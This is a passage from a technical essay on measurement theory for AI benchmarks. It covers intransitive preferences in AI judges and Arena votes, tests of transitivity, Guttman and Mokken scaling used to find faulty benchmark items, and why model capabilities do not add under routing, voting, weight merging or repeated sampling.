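The third source is pooling. Pooling the three types of prompt above produced a cycle even though the judging was perfect, and pooling voters with different tastes can do the same on a single prompt. Pooling can also break the Bradley-Terry model when all voters agree about quality and differ only in how sharply they perceive it. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating differences in quality to log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across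 these people. Suppose that half of a leaderboard's voters have the lowest slope and half the highest, and that A is one unit better than B and B one unit better than C. The pooled win rate is 77 per cent for each one-unit gap, from which the Bradley-Terry model would predict 92 per cent for the two-unit gap, but the pooled rate for that gap is 85 per cent. Linear transitivity still holds because the pooled win rate depends only on the gap and rises with it, but the curve relating them is not logistic.

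Someone who finds a cycle can test these explanations. A cycle that persists when the same judge repeatedly compares the same answers must come from the judge. If a cycle appears only when results from different kinds of prompt or different voters are combined, it comes from pooling, and scoring each kind of prompt or group of voters separately will remove it.

### How often AI judges are intransitive

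Xu and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 written instructions. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so they showed each pair in both orders, asked twice per order and averaged the results. Across four selected sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on between 4 and 8 per cent of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on between 21 and 23 per cent.

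Most of these cases involve ties rather than rock-paper-scissors cycles. The researchers treated any averaged preference between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie, and they counted a result as intransitive if, for example, A tied with B and B with C but A beat C. Luce's axioms allow this pattern when differences are small. Without the tie rule, the rates of intransitivity fell to between 0.25 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25 and 2 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, no longer looks clearly worse. It had often favoured an answer because of its position, and averaging over both orders turned those preferences into ties.

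Position bias also explains most of the intransitivity that remained with the stronger judge. In the set of three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive on 68 of the 805 instructions. It preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, and only one of the 68 intransitive cases was among those 217. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, since some violations occur without it, but in this set the other causes are rare. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but more than doubled the number of intransitive cases, to 153.

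The researchers then had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 models in their study with one another. When they averaged win rates over all instructions, none of the 1,140 possible sets of three models formed an outright cycle. When they instead drew a single judge call for each comparison, with the two answers in random order, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle came from how they ran the judge, since the models' answers were the same in both analyses.

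The balanced data still showed milder departures from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50 per cent, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, so under the model GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate. It actually won 72 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The choice of opponent mattered more. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against one fixed baseline, and under strong transitivity any baseline would give the same order. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline. Only 20 per cent of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of positions on average. Some of these changes must be chance swaps between models next to each other in the ranking. Still, comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry scores brought the ranking closer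 to Arena's, which is based on human votes, raising the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) from 0.82 to 0.86 after a correction for answer length.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for intransitivity that comes from the judges rather than the items they compare. They had seven language models choose repeatedly between jokes, between people in road-accident dilemmas, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life, with 50 items in each set. The models violated strong transitivity more than random noise around any single set of scores would produce. This held for every model and task even when the prompt's wording and the order of the items were fixed. Cities have definite populations and isotopes have definite half-lives, so the items cannot be the source of the violations.

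Their explanation is pooling within the judge, meaning that a language model may follow different transitive orderings on different calls. A statistical model with several orderings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ordering. But pooling doesn't explain every case. Gemma 3 12B showed excess violations on all four tasks, although the fit needed only one ordering on three of them.

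### Cycles in human votes

Xing tested the cycle condition on 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. He dropped the 31 per cent that were ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. He then split the log-odds into a part that can be written as differences between scores and a cyclic remainder. The remainder accounted for 4.2 per cent of the total squared size.

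Random voting error alone would produce some cyclic share, which averaged 2.5 per cent in 2,000 simulations in which the Bradley-Terry model was true. The simulated share was at least as large as the observed share in fewer than one in a hundred simulations (*p* = 0.008), so the votes don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. However, no individual cycle among three models stood out, and the result was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (*p* = 0.06).

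The size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. The best Bradley-Terry fit lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote (an even coin toss carries one bit), and about 0.0013 bits remained after a rough correction for noise. That remainder corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in an even match, or 15 Elo points. This conversion uses Xing's approximation, which relates the loss to the squared error in the log-odds. The error is negligible for models hundreds of points apart, but it isn't small compared with a 25-point lead like Carbon's. The votes compare older models such as Claude 2.1 and GPT-4, so the error on today's leaderboards may be larger or smaller. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, which may be the cause of the effect.

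Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked Arena win rates for transitivity in four kinds of task. Their paper, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, is about finding the best model with the fewest and cheapest comparisons. None of the tasks met the strong condition. Text generation met the moderate condition, search met only the weak one, and image generation and vision contained cycles. In the vision data, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

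These cycles are weak evidence, because Gharat and colleagues treat the observed win rates as exact and report neither vote counts nor margins of error. The three win rates in the image cycle were 52, 52 and 51 per cent. A win rate of 52 per cent is two standard errors from an even split only after about 2,500 votes, and 51 per cent only after about 10,000. For three other public datasets, they required only one comparison per pair. With one vote per pair, three equally good models form a cycle a quarter of the time.

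They did find that in all seven datasets, one model beat every other. This is a weaker condition than transitivity because it doesn't restrict the results among the remaining models, so it justifies naming a winner but not ranking the rest.

### Why a test that finds no cycle is not enough

Tests of transitivity usually assume that it holds and check whether the data contradict it. If they don't, transitivity may hold, or there may be too few votes to detect a violation. Suppose three models form a true cycle in which each beats the next 52 per cent of the time. With 100 votes per pair, such a test would rarely detect the cycle.

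Comparisons cannot reveal a cycle if the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they link the models without closing a loop. Scores then fit any results perfectly, and Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests for the linear condition have no power in this case. AlpacaEval's standard design is a tree, because every model is compared only with the baseline. Linking Xing's 32 models takes only 31 pairs, so his 74 pairs give 43 independent loops to check.

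Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof. His test starts by assuming that weak transitivity fails and asks whether the votes rule this out. Any three models can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test adds up the evidence from the pairs whose results go against it. A pair with *n* votes and an observed win rate *p* contributes

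2*n*[*p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2(1 − *p*))].

The test statistic is the smallest such total over all sets of three models and both directions. If the statistic exceeds about 4.23, the test accepts weak transitivity, with about a 5 per cent risk of accepting it wrongly.

For example, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. These results look transitive, but only the votes between A and C count against the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Those votes contribute 4.03 to the statistic, just short of the threshold. If each result were 61 to 39, the statistic would be 4.88 and the test would accept transitivity. A 25-point Elo lead predicts a win rate of 53.6 per cent, and at that rate it would take roughly 800 votes per pair to reach the threshold. A single group of three closely matched models can therefore keep the test from accepting transitivity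 for a whole leaderboard.

In simulations with 3 to 15 items, Toyoda's test kept the rate of wrong acceptances close to 5 per cent even in the worst case. An earlier test, which assumes that no pair is close to even, exceeded that rate when two pairs were exactly even. But Toyoda's test needs the same number of votes on every pair, and the Arena data that Xing analysed cover only 74 of 496 possible pairs, with unequal numbers of votes. Toyoda leaves uneven data and tests of strong transitivity to future work. To use the test as it stands, Arena would have to schedule a balanced set of comparisons instead of relying on the pairs its visitors happened to see.

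## Whether test items line up from easy to hard: Guttman and Mokken scales

Each cell of a model-by-item matrix compares a model with an item, whereas head-to-head votes compare two models. This suggests placing models and items on the same line, so that each model solves exactly the items at or below its own position. The sociologist Louis Guttman described such arrangements in the 1940s. On a *Guttman scale*, anyone who solves an item also solves every easier one.

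### The pattern that rules out a line

The earlier matrix of three models and six items isn't a Guttman scale. Model A solves item 3 but not item 5, and model B does the opposite:

| | Item 3 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |

A's results put item 5 further along the line than item 3, and B's results put item 3 further along than item 5, so no line fits both. In 1969 the mathematical psychologists Ducamp and Falmagne proved that this two-by-two pattern is the only obstacle. In a finite matrix, we can find a number *f* for every model and a number *g* for every item such that

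*a* solves *x* if and only if *f*(*a*) ≥ *g*(*x*)

exactly when the following holds for all models *a* and *b* and all items *x* and *y*: if *a* solves *x* and *b* solves *y*, then *a* solves *y* or *b* solves *x*.

If such numbers exist, the condition must hold, because whichever of *a* and *b* has the higher number solves both items. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. Then no two models can each solve an item that the other fails, so for any two models, one solves everything that the other does. Let *f*(*a*) be the number of items that *a* solves, and let *g*(*x*) be the lowest such count among the models that solve *x*. (If no model solves *x*, let *g*(*x*) be any number above all the counts.) If *a* solves *x*, its count is at least *g*(*x*) by definition. If *a*'s count is at least *g*(*x*), then *a* solves at least as many items as some model that solves *x*, so it solves everything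 that model does, including *x*.

On a Guttman scale, the relation "A solves every item that B solves" is a weak order, and choosing a different subset of the items can't reverse the order of two models. A model's score also determines which items it solved, though the scores still represent only an order. Six right-or-wrong items allow 64 different patterns of answers, but a Guttman scale allows at most seven, one for each score from 0 to 6.

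A real benchmark will almost never form a perfect Guttman scale, because a single slip can make a model fail an easy item while passing a harder one. Slips can depend on the prompt's wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten variants of each prompt. For instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5's score fell from 96 to 88 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 83 to 40. If each variant had been an independent attempt with the original success rate, the scores would have fallen to about 66 and 16. Failures therefore cluster on particular items, but for Qwen3-32B many cells of the matrix still depend on the prompt's wording.

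### Counting violations: Loevinger's H

The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a measure of how close a matrix comes to a Guttman scale. Take two items and count a violation whenever a model solves the harder one but fails the easier one. Then

*H* = 1 − (observed violations) / (violations expected by chance).

Suppose 80 of 100 models solve the easy item and 40 solve the hard one. If the two results were unrelated, a fifth of the 40 models that solve the hard item, or 8 models, would violate the order by failing the easy one. If only 2 models do this, *H* is 1 − 2/8, or .75. *H* is 1 for a perfect Guttman scale, 0 for unrelated items, and negative if violations are more common than expected by chance.

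*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) gives an equivalent formula, which divides the covariance of the two items by the largest covariance their difficulties allow. An ordinary correlation does not correct for difficulty. In this example it is only about .31, because two items that differ this much in difficulty cannot correlate above about .41. To get the *H* of one item, we add up the observed and expected violations over all the pairs that contain it. For the *H* of a whole test, we add them up over every pair.

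By convention, researchers reject a scale whose *H* is below .3 and call a scale weak from .3 to .4, medium from .4 to .5 and strong above that. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), a study of a questionnaire about people's reliance on chatbots, applies the .3 minimum to single items and reports values from .42 to .64. The minimum is lenient. In the example, the pair would still pass, with an *H* of .375, if five models solved the hard item and failed the easy one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, list the arbitrary cut-offs among the known criticisms of the method.

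*H* also depends on which models are in the table. Suppose 50 weak models each have a 65 per cent chance of solving the easy item and a 10 per cent chance of solving the hard one, and 50 strong models have chances of 95 and 70 per cent. Within each group, success on one item is unrelated to success on the other. On average, the 100 models solve the easy item 80 times and the hard one 40 times, as before, with 3.5 violations. This gives an *H* of about .56. If we drop the weak models, *H* falls to 0, although the items and the strong models haven't changed. A leaderboard that mixes small old models with large new ones will therefore tend to have a higher *H* than one limited to frontier models.

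### Mokken's two models

The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken replaced Guttman's certainties with probabilities. A *Mokken scale* assumes only that success becomes likelier, or at least no less likely, as ability rises. His more permissive statistical model, *monotone homogeneity*, has three assumptions:

- Each test-taker has a single level of ability.
- The chance of solving any item never falls as ability rises.
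- Among test-takers of equal ability, success on one item gives no information about success on another (*local independence*).

*Double monotonicity* adds that the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Here are the chances of success on three items for models at three levels of ability:

| | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | .50 | .70 | .90 |
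| Item 2 | .30 | .50 | .70 |
| Item 3 | .10 | .60 | .95 |

Every row rises, so all three items are compatible with monotone homogeneity. Items 1 and 2 also satisfy double monotonicity, because item 2 is harder at every level. Adding item 3 violates double monotonicity, because item 3 is the hardest item for the weak model and the easiest for the strong one.

Monotone homogeneity is enough to justify ranking models by total score. For any level of ability, the share of models above it is at least as large among those that solve 70 items as among those that solve 60. Chance can still put two particular models in the wrong order, but choosing different items would not systematically reverse them. Double monotonicity, which this ranking doesn't require, justifies calling one item harder than another regardless of the model, and it lets us expect a model to do at least as well on easier items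 as on harder ones. Neither statistical model makes the gaps between scores meaningful. The Rasch model, covered in a later section, is meant to do so by also fixing the shape of the curve that relates ability to success.

If monotone homogeneity holds, no two items should have a negative covariance across models, apart from sampling error, and anyone can check this. Truong and colleagues derive this result from the Rasch model, but their proof uses only rising curves and local independence. Passing the check doesn't establish a single ability because, as they also point out, items drawing on several abilities will have positive covariances if the abilities correlate positively and each helps on every item that uses it.

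### Whether models find the same items hard

No published study appears to report values of *H* for a model-by-item matrix, so we don't know which AI benchmarks would reach even the lenient minimum of .3. Researchers could calculate *H* from the item-level results that Desai and colleagues have released for their 53 models. But many matrices have far fewer models than items. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists one with 48 models and 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and one with 14 systems and 812 tasks for WebArena, a test of web navigation. If 11 of 14 systems solve an easy task and 6 solve a hard one, only about 1.3 violations are expected by chance, so a single violation lowers *H* for that pair from 1 to .22.

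*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence by showing that small parts of benchmarks can stand in for the whole. For the multiple-choice test MMLU, 767 of the 14,042 items reproduced the full scores of other models with an average error of one percentage point and almost exactly the same ranking. We would expect something like this under monotone homogeneity, but also under other structures. The method describes each item by several numbers, groups similar items, picks one from each group and weights it by the group's size. A benchmark that mixed several abilities could shrink just as well, because the selected items would preserve the mixture.

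Comparing item difficulty across test-takers gives more direct evidence. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024), which tested language models on Chinese college entrance examinations, found only a weak correlation between a question's difficulty and the share of marks that models earned on it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reported that almost every frontier model of the time made mistakes on almost every one of a set of simple benchmarks, even after the researchers had removed faulty questions. If a strong model fails an item that nearly all models solve, some weaker model has probably solved that item while failing a harder one that the strong model solves, which is the forbidden pattern.

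More recent models are stronger, but what they find difficult still only partly matches what people find difficult. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Most models did better on puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18 per cent of the puzzles that all three judgments missed and 47 per cent of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three missed, and the researchers inspected these puzzles without finding a single reason for its success. This success would violate a common scale only if Sol also failed puzzles that those people solved. Otherwise, Sol may simply be further along the scale than the people were.

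Models may also rank items similarly by difficulty even when their rankings differ from people's. *RELIC* (2025) gives a model the grammar of an artificial language and asks whether a string of symbols belongs to it. When the researchers ranked grammars and strings by each model's accuracy, most models' rankings were similar. The rankings of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini were closer to each other than to the rest, probably because these two models tend to answer yes. A model with this tendency does well on strings that belong to the language and badly on others, whatever their length, so its order of difficulty differs from other models'. This violates double monotonicity, and the cause is a preference for one answer more than a difference in ability.

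### Items that stronger models fail more often

Monotone homogeneity fails if an item becomes less likely to be marked correct as ability rises. A wrong answer key can cause this. Suppose the key to a four-option question names a wrong option. A model that guesses blindly gets credit 25 per cent of the time. A model that picks the true answer 94 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options, gets credit 2 per cent of the time.

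Truong and colleagues used such reversals to search for faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Earlier reviewers had found 88 of 997 questions invalid. Truong and colleagues computed three statistics for each question. The first was a scalability statistic from Mokken's method, which adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with sampling noise. The second was the question's correlation with the total score. The third was its average *tetrachoric correlation* with the other questions, which estimates how strongly two continuous traits behind the right-or-wrong results would correlate. All three found invalid questions faster than simpler methods did, but each missed some that the others caught.

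The researchers then flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks and gave them to reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical benchmarks and a native speaker for a Thai one. On the benchmark with the highest rate, reviewers confirmed faults in 84 per cent of the flagged questions. This result supports the general approach more than it supports Mokken's statistic, because the researchers flagged these questions by tetrachoric correlation alone.

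Some of the faults penalised better answers. One GSM8K question gives prices in dollars and cents, but the scoring software accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the question's notation were marked wrong. A prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote a story about an actual bird scored higher than models that understood the slang. In the Thai benchmark, the software that transcribed the scanned exam misread a seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

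Grading errors can outnumber faulty questions. The researchers inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K as scored by the Stanford project HELM, and judged about 30 invalid. Grading caused 93 per cent of these. Such faults also affect leaderboards. According to Truong and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier group revised the questions, and second from the top afterwards.

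Hardy and colleagues tested how well *H* and more than a hundred other statistics detect faulty items, using repeated samples of 50 models and 200 items from three benchmarks with known faulty items. *H* had an average rank of about 35, and a new measure of theirs came first with an average rank of about 13. For right-or-wrong items, they calculate the new measure by squaring an item's correlation with each other item, keeping the original sign, and averaging the results. On the full data, it ranked a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one between 86 and 91 per cent of the time. The researchers warn that methods of this kind may flag sound items if a benchmark covers several abilities.

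### Other causes of violations

Guessing lowers *H* even when knowledge forms a perfect Guttman scale. Suppose 80 of 100 models know the answer to an easy item and 40 of these also know the answer to a hard one. Without guessing, *H* is 1. If both items have four options and models guess whenever they don't know the answer, about 85 models get the easy item right and 55 the hard one. Of the 15 models that fail the easy item, about 4 guess the hard one correctly, compared with about 8 expected if the items were unrelated. *H* is then about .55. But guessing doesn't violate monotone homogeneity, because each item's success rate still rises with ability, starting from 25 per cent instead of zero. Open-ended items would remove most of this effect.

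Models can also share a bias towards certain answers. Truong and colleagues note that many language models favour "All of the above" when it is an option. In most of the subjects they examined, that option was usually correct when it appeared, so models did unusually well on some difficult questions. Such items look easier than they are when models share this bias, and a correct answer from one of these models is weak evidence that it has the knowledge being tested.

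Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, produces violations in the rows of the affected models rather than in the columns of particular items. A model that memorised a random tenth of a benchmark will solve some very hard items while failing easier ones. If it memorised everything, it moves to the top of the scale, and *H* doesn't reveal the problem. Testing the same models on new items of the same kind can detect both cases, because the contaminated models should lose their advantage.

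A test that measures several abilities produces a different pattern of violations. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, violations will be common between algebra and geometry items and rare within each subject. *H* will then be higher for each subject than for the whole test. Correcting the answer key won't help, because the items are sound. In such cases, Hardy and colleagues recommend applying their method to each topic separately. Desai and colleagues likewise hold that a benchmark whose items don't share a single trait needs a closer look but isn't necessarily invalid.

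### How deleting items can manufacture a scale

Test builders often change or delete items until the rest fit the chosen statistical model. *TopicResponse* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the usual procedure for one kind of educational test and automates it. The researchers' program extracts topics from students' forum posts and adjusts them so that the pattern of who writes about which topic fits the Rasch model. An earlier program of theirs did the same for the Guttman scale. As a separate check, the researchers asked experts whether the topics made sense. Because the program looked for topics that would fit, the good fit by itself isn't evidence that students differ in a single ability.

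The danger is greater when the models are related. Suppose 100 models come from four families of 25 identical models, and a separate coin toss decides whether each family solves each of 1,600 items. The four families have 16 possible patterns of success, so about 100 items will show each pattern. If we keep only the items solved by family 1 alone, by families 1 and 2 alone, or by families 1, 2 and 3 alone, the remaining 300 or so items form a perfect Guttman scale with an *H* of 1. The families score about 300, 200, 100 and 0, although no family is better than another. If there had been a separate toss for each model instead, almost certainly no two of the 1,600 items would have formed a perfect Guttman scale.

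Truong and colleagues warn that models from one developer, though not identical, share training data, designs and settings, which reduces the effective number of test-takers. This makes high values of *H* more likely to arise by chance, and deleting items then selects for those chance values, although two families with opposite strengths can lower *H*. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. When Desai and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their correlations, they resample whole families of models instead of single models, so that near-copies don't count as independent evidence. The same could be done for *H*.

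Deletion can also change what the test covers. If a benchmark has 70 algebra items and 30 geometry items, removing the items that fit worst may leave only algebra. The remaining items may scale well, but their total no longer ranks models in mathematics as a whole. It is safer to use the statistics to choose which items an expert should read, as Truong and colleagues do, and to remove an item only if the expert finds a fault. A builder who wants to select items by fit can select them using some model families and calculate *H* on others. In the coin-toss example, the 300 selected items would have an *H* of about zero on average for new families that also tossed coins.

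## Why model capabilities cannot be added like lengths

The scores examined so far support at most an ordering of models. They would carry more information if combining two models produced a third whose capability was the sum of theirs, as joining two rods end to end produces a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Engineers already combine models by routing questions between them, letting them vote, averaging their parameters, or sampling many answers and keeping a correct one. An operation counts as addition only if it satisfies the axioms of *extensive measurement*, which go back to Hölder's 1901 paper.

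Here *a* ≻ *b* means that *a* has more of the attribute than *b*, *a* ~ *b* means that they have equal amounts, and *na* means *n* copies of *a* joined together.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is transitive and complete | The things form a ranking, ties allowed |
| Associativity | (*a* ∘ *b*) ∘ *c* ~ *a* ∘ (*b* ∘ *c*) | Grouping makes no difference |
| Monotonicity | *a* ≽ *b* if and only if *a* ∘ *c* ≽ *b* ∘ *c* | Joining the same thing to both sides keeps their order |
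| Positivity | *a* ∘ *b* ≻ *a* | Joining anything on gives more |
| Archimedean condition | For any *a* and *b*, some *n* gives *na* ≻ *b* | Enough copies of a small thing exceed a large one |

Narens and Luce add solvability, which requires that if *a* exceeds *b*, there is some *c* small enough that *a* still equals or exceeds *b* ∘ *c*. If all six axioms hold, we can assign each *a* a positive number *f*(*a*) so that the numbers preserve the order and satisfy *f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

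Unlike solvability, the five axioms in the table hold in every structure that has additive numbers. Positivity, for instance, must hold because *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) is larger than *f*(*a*) whenever *f*(*b*) is positive. One clear violation of any of the five therefore rules out additive numbers for that operation, however we rescale the scores. The ceiling on percentages does not rule them out, because even though two scores of 60 cannot make 120, some rescaled version of them might still add.

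### Routing each item to a model that solves it

A *router* sends each question to one of several models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) defines an *oracle* router as one that picks, in hindsight, a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. A system that joins models with an oracle router therefore solves every item that at least one of them solves. If we rank systems by the number of items they solve, they form a weak order. Joining is also associative, because how we group the models doesn't change which items the combined system solves.

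Positivity fails because two identical copies of a model solve the same items as one. The Archimedean condition fails too. A standard sequence, the counterpart of the marks on a ruler, consists of copies. A hundred copies of a model that solves 50 items still solve only 50, so no number of copies will exceed a model that solves 60.

Monotonicity fails even when the models differ:

| | Items solved | Score alone | Score when joined with C |
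|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 41 to 95 | 55 | 95 |
| Model C | 1 to 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model A outscores model B, but B and C together outscore A and C together. On an additive scale, the first result would require A to have a larger value than B, and the second would require the reverse. A model's contribution depends on which items its partner fails, so no single number for the model can represent it.

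If two models solve no items in common, their counts do add. Luce and Suppes explain that probability has the same restriction, since it is additive only for events that cannot occur together, and that measurement theory can be adapted to cover operations that apply only to certain pairs. But only the counts add, as with pooled sets of items, and real models overlap heavily. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) ran three open models thirty times each on 500 mathematics problems, and all three solved 243 of them every time.

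The gain from an oracle varies widely. Choosing the best of Chen's three models for each problem raised accuracy only from 96.1 to 97.4 per cent. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), the oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points on five benchmarks. Luck can account for part of such a gap. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found that for models separated only by light additional training, randomly reassigning the responses among the models reproduced much of the gap. In *The Routing Plateau*, however, most of the gap on one set of 5,000 questions remained when the researchers judged each model by the majority of ten answers.

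An oracle needs the answer key to choose among the models' answers. Without the key, combining models can lower the score. Li and colleagues found that a commercial router's average accuracy was 24.7 per cent below that of GPT-5, the best single model, even though the router could choose GPT-5. In *OrchSLM* (2026), the share of questions that at least one small model answered correctly kept rising as the pool grew, but actual routing accuracy typically peaked at three or four models.

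### Majority vote

If a vote counts as correct only when more than half of the models are right, a pair succeeds only when both models are right, so it can never beat its better member, as Kim points out in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026). Kim also tested all 4,060 possible trios of 30 language models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. In every trio, the other two models solved some item that the strongest one failed, yet voting beat the strongest model in only 9.98 per cent. The figure rose to 18.71 per cent when Kim used half of the items to identify the strongest model and the other half to test the vote.

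Positivity therefore fails for most trios, and it can fail for larger groups too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

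Voting would not be additive even if models' errors were independent. Three models that are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently, score 64.8 per cent by majority vote. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, they score 35.2 per cent. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that repeated votes by a single model converge on its most common answer, so more votes make failure more certain when that answer is wrong.

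Majority voting also breaks associativity, because the result can depend on how the models are grouped. Nine models voting together need five correct answers for the majority to be correct. If they vote in three groups of three, and the groups then vote, four correct answers are enough when two fall in one group and two in another.

### Merging weights and adding compute

*Merging* combines the parameters of several networks into one network, most simply by averaging them. The networks are usually copies of one original that developers have trained further on different tasks. Positivity fails because the average of two identical networks is the same network. Associativity fails because the result depends on the order of averaging. If we average *a* with *b* and then average the result with *c*, *c* gets half the weight, but if we average *b* with *c* first, *a* gets half.

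Monotonicity appears to fail in practice. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), vision networks averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy on their own tasks after 256 training steps and 90.0 per cent after 2,048. Yet under three common merging methods, the less trained networks produced merged models about 3 per cent more accurate. The figures for individual networks are averages, so they don't show that every longer-trained network was better. The gains from merging also shrink quickly. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), the improvement from each further network fell roughly as the inverse square of the number already merged, and six networks typically gave 90 per cent of the total gain.

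Training compute is easier to add because it is a physical resource. Perrier lists training time, energy use and parameter count as ratio scales, and suggests an additive rule only for resource use. Within one family of models, compute can rank the models by capability without measuring how much more capable one is than another. Suppose every model follows the same training recipe, more compute always gives a more capable model, and joining two models means training a new one with their combined compute. All five axioms then hold, with compute as the additive number. They would hold however quickly or slowly capability grew with compute, because the operation adds only the compute budgets.

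Monotonicity requires equal things to stay equal when we join the same thing to both, and this fails across training recipes. Suppose models A and B are equally capable, but A needed 10 units of compute with a new recipe and B needed 40 with an old one. If we add 40 units to each and keep their recipes the same, A's compute rises fivefold while B's only doubles, so A will probably become more capable than B.

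### Repeated sampling, where one item does have an additive scale

Copies become useful when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Chen separates two cases. A router that must commit to one model per question gains nothing from a second copy, because the best available chance of success stays the same. If any correct answer counts, the copy helps. When two independent attempts at an item succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that at least one succeeds is

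1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If attempts are independent, their chances of failure multiply. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the values −ln(1 − *p*) add, where *p* is each attempt's chance of success. An attempt with a 50 per cent chance gets 0.69, and two such attempts get 1.39, which corresponds to 75 per cent. All five axioms hold for chances strictly between 0 and 1, and repeated attempts form a standard sequence. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem.

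Combining independent attempts at an item gives a real additive scale, but it measures how readily a system hits on the answer to that particular item. Blind guessing also scores on this scale. Five independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt by a model that is right 75 per cent of the time.

Averaging over items destroys the additivity. In the earlier example, model A always solves the same 60 per cent of the items, and model B has a 30 per cent chance on each. One attempt by A scores 60, which is between the scores for two attempts by B (51) and three (about 66). On an additive scale, two attempts by A would therefore lie between four and six by B. But two attempts by A still score 60, which is below the 76 for four attempts by B.

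Chen's results contain a milder sign of the same problem. Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super both scored 96.1 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 76.2. By monotonicity, three attempts by Nano should beat one attempt by each of the three models, but both combinations scored about 98 per cent. This is only weak evidence because the scores are so close to the ceiling.

### Could the number of attempts serve as a ruler?

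The share of items that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, called *coverage* or pass@*k*, often grows very regularly. If θ is the model's chance of success on a randomly chosen item, then

coverage(*k*) = 1 − E[(1 − θ)<sup>*k*</sup>],

where E is the average over items. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of very hard items follows a power law, the share of items still unsolved shrinks in proportion to *k*<sup>−α</sup>, where α depends on how common such items are. With α = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. Items that the model can never solve set a limit, as Bay and Yearick note, so the Archimedean condition fails whenever another model's score lies above that limit.

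Attempts could be a unit of capability only if the ratio of attempts at which two models perform equally stayed constant. If one attempt by a strong model matches ten by a weak one, two must match twenty. Regular growth in performance as attempts increase would not be enough by itself. Curves that follow a power law with the same exponent would meet this condition, so the idea is testable.

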